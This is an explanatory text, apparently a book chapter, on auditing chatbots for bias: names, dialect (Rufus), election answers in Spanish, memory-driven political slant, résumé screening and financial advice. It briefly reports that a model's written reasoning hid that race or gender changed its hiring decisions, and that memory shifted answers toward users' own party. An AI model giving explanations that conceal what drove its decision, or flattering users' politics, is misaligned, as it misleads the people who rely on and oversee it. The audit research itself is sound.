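The best-known study of names in a consumer chatbot is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. It examined fairness towards the person using ChatGPT, whereas résumé tests concern people whom the system judges for someone else. The researchers had models answer the same requests for users with different names, across 66 kinds of task. A second language model then compared the answers and described how they differed.

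OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that when users asked for a story, the main character's gender tended to match the one the user's name suggested. Users with female-associated names also got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. Fewer than 1 percent of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype, but the others could still be unwanted. If a user named Emma regularly got a simpler explanation than a man who asked the same question, she could lose useful detail even if no single answer contained a stereotype.

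People who type the same prompt can want different things, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. Asked for "5 simple projects for ECE", ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William. Guessing from gender might be right more often than guessing at random, but it would still give the wrong answer to women named Jessica who study engineering. Asking users which subject they mean would work for everyone.

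Names are also weak stand-ins for groups. Many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names, so a test that uses such names does not measure how a chatbot treats them. A user may also have a different background from the one their name suggests. Such tests can show that the system responds differently to certain names, but an auditor needs further evidence to claim that it treats a whole group differently.

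OpenAI was still running a version of the test in 2026. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, describes more than 600 conversations in which users introduce themselves with a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then make a request. GPT-4o, by then an old model, rates the answers for harmful differences in stereotypes. Unlike the 2024 study, this version does not compare names associated with different races.

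The developers chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini. They consider these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so they divide the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. That factor may not hold for a newer model, whose faults may lie in other tasks. Selecting prompts this way also favours newer models. Some prompts will have appeared to produce a lot of bias partly by chance, and others will have exposed faults specific to GPT-4o-mini, so almost any other model would probably score better on them.

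OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists no bias chapter among the nine that come before its chapter on severe risks. The GPT-5.6 card had one there. OpenAI may still run the bias test without giving it a chapter.

### Dialect and the Rufus audit

Dialect is harder to vary than a name because it affects the whole message. Researchers found covert dialect bias in language models using pairs of tweets, one in African American English and the other a crowdworker's "translation" into standard English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, object that these pairs differ in more than dialect. The instructions told crowdworkers to correct punctuation, expand abbreviations and remove emoticons. Some also removed swear words, despite being told to keep most of them. In more than 10 percent of the pairs,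 the original contained more swearing than the translation. A model might therefore rate the original lower for its swearing or informality.

Tweets are also a poor guide to how people ask a chatbot for help. Harvey and colleagues propose a five-step audit in which the auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic requests, rewrites them in several dialects, sends every version, and compares the quality of the answers. Ideally, speakers of each dialect write the requests themselves. If the auditor can't afford this, Harvey and colleagues recommend a rewriting program based on linguists' records of each dialect, and advise against using a language model, which tends to exaggerate dialect features.

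Researchers tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, responds differently to different dialects of English, using questions that Amazon had suggested or reported from real shoppers. A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, and the researchers kept the standard American version for comparison. They then made each version progressively less formal by removing capitals, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, 120 per dialect, which they entered by hand in the Amazon app. They cleared the chat history each time and sent each prompt only once, because Rufus consistently gave the same response to a repeated prompt.

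The researchers marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack information, and as incorrect if the content was wrong. For a question about a product, a correct answer had to point to relevant text on the product's page. After correction for multiple comparisons, Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to questions in standard American English. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors in the questions made the results worse, especially for the less favoured dialects.

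Many of the failures came from one grammatical feature. African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus failed on 25 of 36 product questions without the verb (69 percent), searching for other products instead of answering. It failed on 6 of 108 otherwise identical questions with the verb (6 percent). These prompts were variants of a much smaller set of questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is very large. This comparison also identifies a specific fault for Amazon to fix, which an average score for each dialect would not.

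The Chicano English results are less informative because Multi-VALUE left many of those prompts unchanged. Its database records 32 features as present in Chicano English, one of them pervasive, compared with 76 in Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive. The program made so many changes to some Appalachian prompts that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. An auditor who compares dialects this way is partly comparing how heavily the program rewrites the prompts for each one. Harvey and colleagues therefore claim evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, not against the people who speak it.

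### When a copy is good enough

Testing a reconstructed copy of the product would be much faster than entering 720 prompts by hand. Harvey and colleagues would build one only if testing the real product isn't feasible. The auditor should also know the product's model and system prompt, and have API access to that model. If the product has safeguards that the copy lacks, the auditor should not score anything those safeguards affect. For example, if a copy of a tutoring chatbot lacks the real one's calculator, the auditor should not score its arithmetic. Finally, the auditor should send some of the same prompts to the real product and compare the answers.

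Rufus fails two of these conditions because Amazon has not published Rufus's model or system prompt. The researchers made a copy anyway to show what the procedure involves. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt found online that might have come from Rufus, and sent it 1,620 prompts. The copy had no product pages, so they could check only whether its answers were unsure. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and both gave unsure answers more often with the less favoured dialects.

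Agreement above 90 percent is weak evidence that a copy matches the original, because two unrelated chatbots that each gave unsure answers 5 percent of the time would agree that often by chance. A bridge test of the gap between dialects would be a better check. Even a copy that matched Rufus's unsure answers might not match its incorrect ones, which were the more serious problem.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

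People can need the same information whatever language they ask in. A voter in Ohio, for example, has to meet the same deadline whether or not she asks in English. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), of the non-profit research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), used this to compare English with Spanish in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*.

In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states in both languages, which produced 2,400 responses. Fifteen questions per state were ordinary ones about topics such as registration and postal voting, and five contained false or misleading claims. The researchers first compiled full answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors in the responses to the ordinary questions, and seven analysts decided how to code them. An answer passed only if it was accurate, up to date,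 clear and complete.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| **All six** | **71%** | **55%** |

The overall gap between English and Spanish is 16 percentage points. The study's summary describes this as a decline of "16 percent", but it is a decline of about 23 percent relative to the English rate. Roughly two thirds of it came from incomplete answers, which might leave out a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12 percent in English to 18 percent in Spanish. The gap nearly vanished when the question contained a false claim. The models refuted 91 percent of these claims in English and 89 percent in Spanish.

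Each prompt ran only once, so the figures for individual models are less certain than the total. If all answers were independent, GPT-5.5's 7-point drop would be slightly less than two standard errors. The overall gap is much harder to attribute to chance, because it would be almost three standard errors even if six models' answers to the same question counted as one.

ISD reported a suggestion from one of the researchers that fewer sources are available in Spanish. Another possible cause is that models sometimes answered without searching. Only a third of the unsourced answers to ordinary questions were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. About one in six Spanish answers to questions with false claims had no links, compared with 3 percent in English. An auditor could check this by swapping the retrieved pages, as with Emma's and Amina's complaints.

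The researchers queried five of the six models through an API, with web search on but no account or memory. They queried the sixth, Muse Spark, in Meta's own app, so its results are not strictly comparable. The products have also changed since June. In an October update, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT offered voting information "across languages" from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. The June results may therefore not describe what Spanish-speaking ChatGPT users saw just before the November election.

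### Real accounts before the midterm elections

Memory is the hardest signal for an auditor to imitate. Auditors can write a profile for a test account, but a real user's history may mix tax questions, recipes and a child's homework with an occasional remark about politics. In November 2026, a team at Princeton University used real histories instead. The team reported the results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

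The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology, voting intention and demographics, none of which the team passed to ChatGPT. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

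Political scientists chose the questions. Some were about candidates' positions or the current administration, and others were about local election news, such as a Trump rally in Port Huron. Requests for voting advice included a priority, such as "I care most about my cost of living." The extension sent these prepared questions, so the participants' own wording could not affect the results.

Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated each answer's political slant from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers to a question together, in random order, and were not told which had used memory.

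The second answer in each setting serves as a placebo check, showing how much answers differ when the setting stays the same. Suppose one user's answers score 1 and 1 with memory on, and 0 and −1 with it off. The distances between each memory-on answer and each memory-off answer are 1, 2, 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. The two memory-on answers are 0 apart and the two memory-off answers are 1 apart, an average of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 gives an estimated memory effect of 1.0.

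With squared distances, the algebra is the same as for flip rates and placebo rates. Let P be the score of an answer with memory and T the score of one without, with means μP and μT and variances σP² and σT². If the runs are independent,

E[(P − T)²] = (μP − μT)² + σP² + σT².

The average squared distance between answers in the same setting is σP² + σT², so subtracting it removes the run-to-run variation and leaves only (μP − μT)². With ordinary distances, as in the numerical example, the subtraction removes this variation only approximately.

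The effect was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The post describes the subtraction in two ways. Its diagram subtracts the distance between answers in the same setting, but its summary compares the result only with the distance between two memory-off answers. The second method would give 0.5 instead of 1.0 in the example above. It would also leave σP² − σT² in the formula, so a memory that made answers more erratic without shifting their average could look like a source of slant.

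The second main result avoids this problem because it measures direction, and run-to-run variation, which has no consistent direction, tends to average out. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party (p < 0.05). If answers moved equally far for users of both parties, memory would widen the gap between answers to Democrats and answers to Republicans by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.17 points. An audit that averaged the slant over all users could have missed this, because the opposite movements would cancel.

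An average shift of a tenth of a point could mean that every answer moved a little, or that one answer in ten moved by a whole point. In one of the post's examples, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found only 2 such recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but if memory made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance of that.

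Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, although Tameez (2026), writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quotes the post as saying that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

Using AI judges adds some uncertainty. Showing a model answers side by side can enlarge the differences in its ratings, as it did in the dialect ratings by Kondapally and colleagues. The judges may also have recognised some answers that used memory, for example if one mentioned the user's job. The results are also preliminary. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a version republished on 18 November by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the same figures and warns that they may change as the team refines its methods and data.

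The Princeton team notes that with memory switched off, models can often still access a user's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the product. The audit therefore measured only the effect of memory, and the total effect of personalisation could be larger or smaller.

### Simulated users and the cost to privacy

The Princeton design shows that memory changed the answers, but not which remembered fact changed them. A Republican's history might include her party, her church and her job at an oil company. To separate the effects of these facts, an auditor can create test accounts whose memories differ in only one fact, assigned at random. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) studies how the political views that ChatGPT infers affect its answers. It uses both memory and custom instructions, a setting in which users describe how they want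 ChatGPT to respond.

Test accounts are easy to repeat and don't expose anyone's private life, but invented users tend to be too clear-cut. A memory containing four strong opinions on gun control will probably shift an answer more than one containing a single passing remark among a year of recipes. An auditor could use real accounts to find out whether an effect exists and how large it is, then use test accounts to look for its cause.

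Using real accounts exposes participants' private information in ways they may not expect. An answer about health policy might mention a participant's illness because it is stored in the chatbot's memory. Participants in the Princeton study read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and the team ran a program to remove sensitive information. A university ethics board reviewed the study.

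These protections can also affect the measurement. Participants are more likely to hide personal details in answers that used memory, and if the hidden passages are the most personalised, the audit will understate the effect. People willing to install such an extension may also differ from those who refuse. Someone whose history contains an abortion or an immigration problem has good reason to refuse, so the audit may miss the users for whom memory matters most.

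Unless the software prevents it, political test questions sent through someone's account could enter the chat history and influence later answers, including those in the same audit. An auditor should use chats that don't update memory where the product allows it, ask the questions in random order and delete the test conversations afterwards.

OpenAI handled privacy differently in its study of names. A language model analysed private conversations and reported general patterns, so researchers did not have to read the chats. This protects users' privacy from researchers and makes very large samples possible, but outsiders can't check the model's work against the original conversations. The Princeton method lets participants decide what an outside team may see, but extending it from 160 people to 100,000 would be expensive.

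### Service or unequal treatment

People disagree about whether differences like these are a fault. Supporters of personalisation can argue that a good adviser remembers who they are talking to. If Amina has told a chatbot that she is a nurse, it can skip the basics when explaining her prescription. If she has told it that she is deaf, it should not suggest phoning the shop. If the chatbot didn't retain these facts, she would have to repeat them every time, which is also a quality-of-service harm.

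Supporters of personalized answers can argue that impersonal ones are not neutral, because a chatbot that has no information about its user relies on assumptions that suit some people better than others, such as standard English, a middling income and no disability. The people these assumptions serve worst may benefit most from personalization. On this view, the auditor should compare how well each answer meets the user's need, since a difference in wording or emphasis does not prove unfair treatment.

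Opponents of personalized answers can reply that users do not see the answer they would otherwise have received. A customer of a human adviser can ask a friend what the same adviser told him, but few people compare chatbot answers line by line. An inference from a name or dialect also applies a group's average to an individual who may not fit it. Even if more people named Jessica than William work in nurseries, it can be unfair to use that fact to tailor an answer. Someone who mentioned her politics while drafting a letter did not agree to let that remark shape the news she is shown six months later.

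The argument depends partly on what the user asked for. A voter who once told ChatGPT that she worries about hospital closures may be glad if its comparison of the candidates starts with hospitals. Judges might then rate the answer as favouring one party because that party has more to offer on hospitals. A slant rating doesn't show whether an answer like this is relevant to the user's concerns or just flatters her.

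Some of the Princeton questions make it harder to defend these differences as a service to the user. The requests for voting advice already named the user's priority, so ChatGPT did not need memory to find it. Memory affected slant most on questions about news. A Democrat and a Republican who ask what happened at a rally may want different amounts of background, but they are asking about the same events. If memory changes which events an answer reports, that defence is weak.

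An auditor could show participants both answers without labels and ask which is more useful. Their choices would be good evidence about reading level or length but poor evidence about political slant, because people may prefer an answer that matches their views. The auditor would learn more about slant by asking people from both parties whether each answer is a fair account.

The measurement specification should list what must stay the same for every user and what may vary. For a shop, the refund policy and the amount owed must match, while the language, length and level of detail may follow the customer's wishes. For an election, dates, eligibility rules and reported events must match. Whether answers must discuss the issues in the same order is more contested, so the auditor should report differences in order separately instead of combining them with factual errors in a single score.

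## How uneven text becomes an unequal decision

An audit can show that Emma gets longer, warmer or more accurate answers than Amina without showing that Amina loses anything as a result. A chatbot's warmer sign-off to Emma may not affect Amina at all, but if the chatbot summarises both women's job applications for a recruiter, one warm adjective could decide who gets an interview. The consequences depend on what a reader does with the text, which a score of the text alone can't measure.

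The effect of a gap in ratings also depends on how selective the decision is. Suppose a model rates two equally qualified groups, and the ratings follow bell curves of the same width, but Amina's group averages a tenth of a standard deviation lower than Emma's. If an employer sets the cut-off so that half of Emma's group passes, 46 percent of Amina's group will pass, a selection ratio of 0.92. If the employer uses the same ratings but sets the cut-off so that only 1 percent of Emma's group passes, 0.76 percent of Amina's will, and the ratio of 0.76 falls below the four-fifths threshold.

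### From a summary to an interview

Zollo and colleagues built an example in which the text scored equally but the decisions were unequal. GPT-4o wrote 250 fictitious résumés, without names, for a social worker's job in New York. The researchers made four versions of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans. Five small models, all now old, then summarised the 1,000 résumés.

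The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording a summary reproduces. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the reference summaries. For every model, the four groups' average scores were within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B scored highest overall, so a company that wanted good summaries and equal treatment would probably have chosen it.

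Llama-3-70B then acted as the hiring manager. It rated each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the summary, and candidates rated 9 or higher got an interview. When Llama-2-7B wrote the summaries, Llama-3-70B selected white candidates at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic candidates, although the résumés were identical. When Gemma-2-2B wrote them, the largest gap between groups was under 2 percentage points.

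The manager also saw the names, so it could have caused the gap itself. To check this, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The selection rates ranged from 36.4 to 38.4 percent, a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 5.2. This suggests most of the original gap came from the summaries.

The numbers are small, however. With 250 résumés per group, 5.2 points is 13 interviews and 2 points is five. Run-to-run variation adds uncertainty. If two runs of the same résumé led to different decisions in a fifth of cases, the gap between any two groups would have a standard error of 2.8 points. The highest and lowest of four groups will also differ somewhat even if names have no effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that selection can be unequal when ROUGE scores are equal than of how large the inequality is. Zollo and colleagues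 present it as a plausible scenario, not a faithful simulation of hiring, and a human recruiter might react quite differently to the same adjectives.

One pair of summaries, written by Qwen2-7B from the same résumé, shows why ROUGE was the wrong measure:

| | John Harris | Diego Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE score | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 |
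| Words suggesting emotional intelligence | 1 | 0 |
| Manager's decision | Interview | No interview |

The summary for Hernandez was closer to the reference text, but it left out the word "compassionate" and turned work with homeless people into work with "underserved populations". Zollo and colleagues suggest measuring group differences in sentiment, length and words related to the qualities the job requires. Models with larger differences also tended to have larger interview gaps, and Gemma-2-2B did well on both. Five models are too few to establish that these measures predict decisions, so an auditor should test the measures on other models and jobs before relying on them.

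### A larger test of summaries

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, which carried names typical of men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and one evaluative sentence about the candidate's fit for the job. The models had to leave out the candidate's name and refer to everyone as "they".

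Changing the candidate's name hardly affected the factual sentences. It usually had little effect on the evaluative ones, but occasionally it changed them a lot. For one chief executive candidate, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The second phrase sounds more like something the candidate has done.

Two models then rated the candidates from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of name pairs for which the same candidate ended up on different sides of a cut-off of 6, using summaries written by Gemma:

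| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the résumés. These gaps disappeared or became negligible when the judges read only the evaluative sentence, but individual decisions changed more often. An audit of average scores would have passed the evaluative sentences even though a candidate's result could depend on the name.

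Much of this instability was run-to-run variation. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name changed the evaluative sentence unusually strongly, regenerating the summary with the same name did too. Nghiem and colleagues point out that an employer can therefore find most of the unstable cases without knowing anyone's race, by generating each summary twice, and send those cases to a person for review.

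### Models that make the hiring decision

In their hiring audit, Gao and colleagues skipped the summary and asked a model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points a field experiment found among human employers at 108 large US companies.

The old preference for men, like the old racial preference, was absent in the newer models. Across 48,048 pairs per model, GPT-3.5-turbo invited men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no significant gap.

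Models may invite women more often but still value their work less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read them in the role of either an ordinary or a senior recruiter, then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

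Besides different names and pronouns, the versions used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers separated these effects for four of the models using 300 résumés. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the full gap. Part of the headline figure therefore reflects the effect of stereotypically male wording, regardless of the candidate's gender.

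### Medical decisions

Medical decisions are harder to score because more treatment is not always better. If the pain-management audit by Young and Matthews had found a clear gap in opioid prescribing, someone would still have had to decide which group was worse off, since untreated pain and unnecessary opioids both do harm.

An audit can even test the wrong kind of decision. *AgentFairBench* asked AI agents whether to escalate a patient in triage, where staff decide who needs care first. A clinician who checked the cases objected that triage ranks patients by urgency, so a low priority is not a refusal of care. Experts agreed with the study's labels in 67 percent of triage cases, compared with 88 percent in hiring and 92 percent in lending.

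### Financial advice in India

For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o to requests for financial advice on behalf of invented Indians. The personas differed in gender, age, education, employment and, in some sets, caste or home district. The prompts did not state how much money anyone had. GPT-4o estimated each persona's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice, and Mahajan added the three together as "total resources".

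The table shows how much higher the estimates were for men than for women:

| Personas | Responses | Before advice: average | Before advice: median | After advice: average | After advice: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caste or district given | 1,404 | 60.1% | 8.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Caste included | 7,020 | 69.9% | 0% | 49.4% | 15.4% |
| District included | 23,310 | 2.5% | 0% | 7.9% | 15.4% |

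The median is the middle value, so a few very rich personas hardly affect it. In the first set, GPT-4o gave 70-year-olds an average initial wealth of about ₹699,000 and 25-year-olds about ₹14,000, so the oldest personas dominate the averages. The exact averages are also uncertain, because another table in the paper implies gaps of about 48 percent before the advice and 38 percent after it for the first set.

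Mahajan concludes that adding a district sharply reduces the gender gap, because the model then relies less on gender to guess a person's means. But the paper's tables show that everyone in the district set was 25, while the other sets included 13 ages from 18 to 70. Among 25-year-olds with no district given, the median gap after advice was 6.7 percent, less than the 15.4 percent in the district set. The smaller average gap may therefore reflect age. A fair test would compare the same personas with and without the district.

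After advice, the estimates were ₹72,600 lower for Other Backward Classes than for the General caste category, about ₹114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes, and about ₹113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes. Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are official categories for historically disadvantaged groups. Personas with no stated caste got almost the same estimates as the General category. The advice mentioned government schemes in 34 percent of answers to General personas and 74 percent of answers to Scheduled Tribe personas. The more frequent mentions could be stereotyping, or useful information for people who qualify.

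In a language model's comparison of the paired answers, men more often got advice on investing and starting a business, and women on cautious saving and working from home. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's assessments and agreed with 97 percent of them. But the benchmark has only one answer per persona, so it can't show how much answers to the same persona would vary. The sums are also all GPT-4o's estimates, so they reflect its assumptions about men and women, not money that real people gained or lost. *RupeeBias* (2026) extends this kind of audit to 87 identities, including religions and disabilities.

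### Adding a real employer

Many audits give the model a résumé and little else. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a realistic job context changes the result. They used real information technology résumés, varied the names, and always told the model not to discriminate. Without the added job context, the gaps were close to zero, in line with earlier work.

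The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from the careers page of a firm such as Meta or General Motors. Adding Meta's details raised Mistral's preference for Black candidates from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when limited to a yes or no answer. Asking the models for reasoning before the answer removed this gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

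The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, which had been one possible explanation. Some models also responded to indirect cues, favouring members of alumni groups from historically Black colleges when the résumés contained no names.

Karvonen and Marks could nearly remove the gaps in open models by changing the activations. They found a direction u that separated texts about the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups along it. They then replaced each activation v with

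v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

so that every candidate had the same neutral value in that direction. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points, and accuracy on general exam questions fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer without access to the weights can still include its real job description and instructions in the audit. The experiment left out detailed job descriptions, so even these prompts were simpler than most real screening.

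### Why audits disagree about who is favoured

The audits point in several directions:

| Decision | Who did better | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Phone interview, 2023 model | White and male names | About 2 points |
| Phone interview, newer models | Black and female names, or nobody | Up to 3 points for race, 5.8 for gender |
| Interview, with company details | Black and female candidates | Up to 12 points |
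| Salary estimate | Men | 1.0–2.8% |
| Pain treatment | No significant gap after full correction | – |
| Estimated resources after financial advice | Men | 47% on average, 20% at the median |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models. Gao and colleagues think that newer post-training reduced models' preference for white and male names and sometimes reversed it, though developers also changed much else between versions.

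An audit's result also depends on which output it measures. A DeepSeek model invited women 2.1 points more often than men in the phone-interview audit, while in another audit DeepSeek estimated higher salaries for men. The versions and prompts may have differed, but the two results don't contradict each other, because an employer could interview more women and still pay them less.

Studies also signal identity in different ways. A name, a college and a dialect may all suggest that someone is Black, but models can respond differently to each. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, found that dialect triggered stereotypes that direct questions about race did not reveal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes this problem.

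The form of the question can affect a model's decision as much as the candidate's identity. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used an analysis fixed in advance to test hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking the applications had about as large an effect as changing the names. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty larger than the study's margin of 0.067 positions, but the lending and triage data were not.

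Averaging all published hiring audits would therefore produce a figure that describes no employer's system.

### Whether standard benchmarks predict realistic gaps

Developers often report scores on short bias tests instead of testing each use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether such scores predict bias in longer, more realistic texts. They gave seven models standard tests of gender and occupation, such as deciding whether "he" refers to the physician or the secretary in a sentence. The same models then wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, each featuring someone in one of 40 occupations.

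The researchers used matching measures for both kinds of task. If m and f are the shares of texts about men and women in an occupation, one measure averages m − f over all occupations and another averages |m − f|. A model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman scores 0 on the first, because the two differences cancel, and 1 on the second. A third measures how closely the texts follow stereotypes.

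Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from choosing a size at random. Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar lack of agreement between the standard tests and the realistic tasks.

Results on the realistic tasks didn't match each other either, so a good result for bedtime stories is weak evidence about language exercises. These results cover only seven old models and one kind of bias, so they can't prove that no benchmark is predictive. But a deployer who cites a developer's benchmark score as evidence that a hiring tool is fair would need to show that the score predicts hiring decisions.

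### When a person makes the decision

In most of these experiments, a language model stood in for the person who would act on the output. A human recruiter might notice a poor summary and check the résumé, or might accept whatever the software recommends.

A simple model shows what to measure. Suppose an AI system recommends a share r of a group. The recruiter invites a recommended candidate with probability h₁ and any other candidate with probability h₀. The group's invitation rate is then

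h₀ + (h₁ − h₀)·r.

Suppose the recruiter invites a share h₁ of recommended candidates and a share h₀ of the rest, and these shares are the same for both groups. The gap in invitations is then (h₁ − h₀) times the gap in recommendations. For example, if the system recommends 60 percent of Emmas and 50 percent of Aminas, and the recruiter invites 70 percent of those recommended and 20 percent of the rest, the 10-point gap in recommendations becomes a 5-point gap in invitations.

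The recruiter can also enlarge the gap. If she invites 30 percent of the rejected Emmas but only 10 percent of the rejected Aminas, the invitation rates are 54 and 40 percent, a gap of 14 points. If she invites 20 percent of the rejected Emmas and 30 percent of the rejected Aminas, both rates are 50 percent. Her review then closes the gap between the groups, though some individuals still lose out because of the system's recommendation.

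*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), another hiring audit, cites an experiment in which, according to its title, biased recommendations "alter human decision making and limit human autonomy". This suggests that people don't ignore a biased system. To learn whether they reduce, reproduce or widen the gap in its recommendations, an auditor needs to know how often they invite candidates from each group with biased recommendations, with unbiased ones and with none.

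Reading the system's explanations may not help a recruiter correct the gap. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who saw only one version of a résumé would have had no warning that either had affected the decision.

### Linking a text to a real outcome

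To test whether uneven summaries reduce people's chances of getting an interview, an auditor could run an experiment with real recruiters. A model would summarise each résumé twice, once with the name Emma and once with the name Amina, and the auditor would remove the names from both summaries. Each recruiter would then see one of the two summaries under one of the two names, each chosen at random. If the summary written for Emma led to more interviews whichever name was at the top, the text caused the difference. Recruiters would be showing their own bias if the name changed their decisions about the same summary.

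Such an experiment needs many decisions because each recruiter can judge only one version of a résumé; they would notice if they saw it twice. If about 40 percent of candidates get interviews, the auditor could need about 1,500 decisions for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The auditor should also include the full résumé if recruiters normally have it, since they may use the summary only to decide which résumés to open.

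To measure the effect on its own hiring, which an experiment with invented candidates doesn't do, an employer could randomly assign incoming applications to recruiters who work with or without the AI summaries, and compare the gap between groups in interviews, job offers and starting pay. Random assignment matters because real applicants named Emma and Amina may differ in experience. If the gap is larger with the summaries, the tool made it worse. The employer would need to keep each summary the recruiters saw so that an auditor could trace the difference to the text.

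The effects of financial advice may take decades to appear. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes a study by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues that simulated them. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial advice, sent the requests to language models and calculated how people who followed the answers would fare through job losses and falling markets. For most people, following the advice would bring their saving and investing closer to what economists recommend. This method can estimate how a small difference in advice affects lifetime wealth, but it assumes that people follow the advice. Testing that assumption would require tracking where real savers put their money.

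## How audits are repeated after release

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. An employer that tested its summaries in January and found Emma and Amina treated alike may still cite that result in December, when much of the system may have changed.

### Why a result expires

A developer can adjust or replace a model. A host, which runs other companies' models and sells access to them, can serve an altered version under the same name. Deployers edit their system prompts, documents and filters.

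A gap can also change when the users change but the system does not. In the earlier shop example, the gap was 2 points for late parcels and 20 points for damaged goods. Damaged goods made up a tenth of complaints, so the overall gap was 3.8 points. If a badly packed line of glassware raises that share to three tenths, the overall gap becomes 7.4 points.

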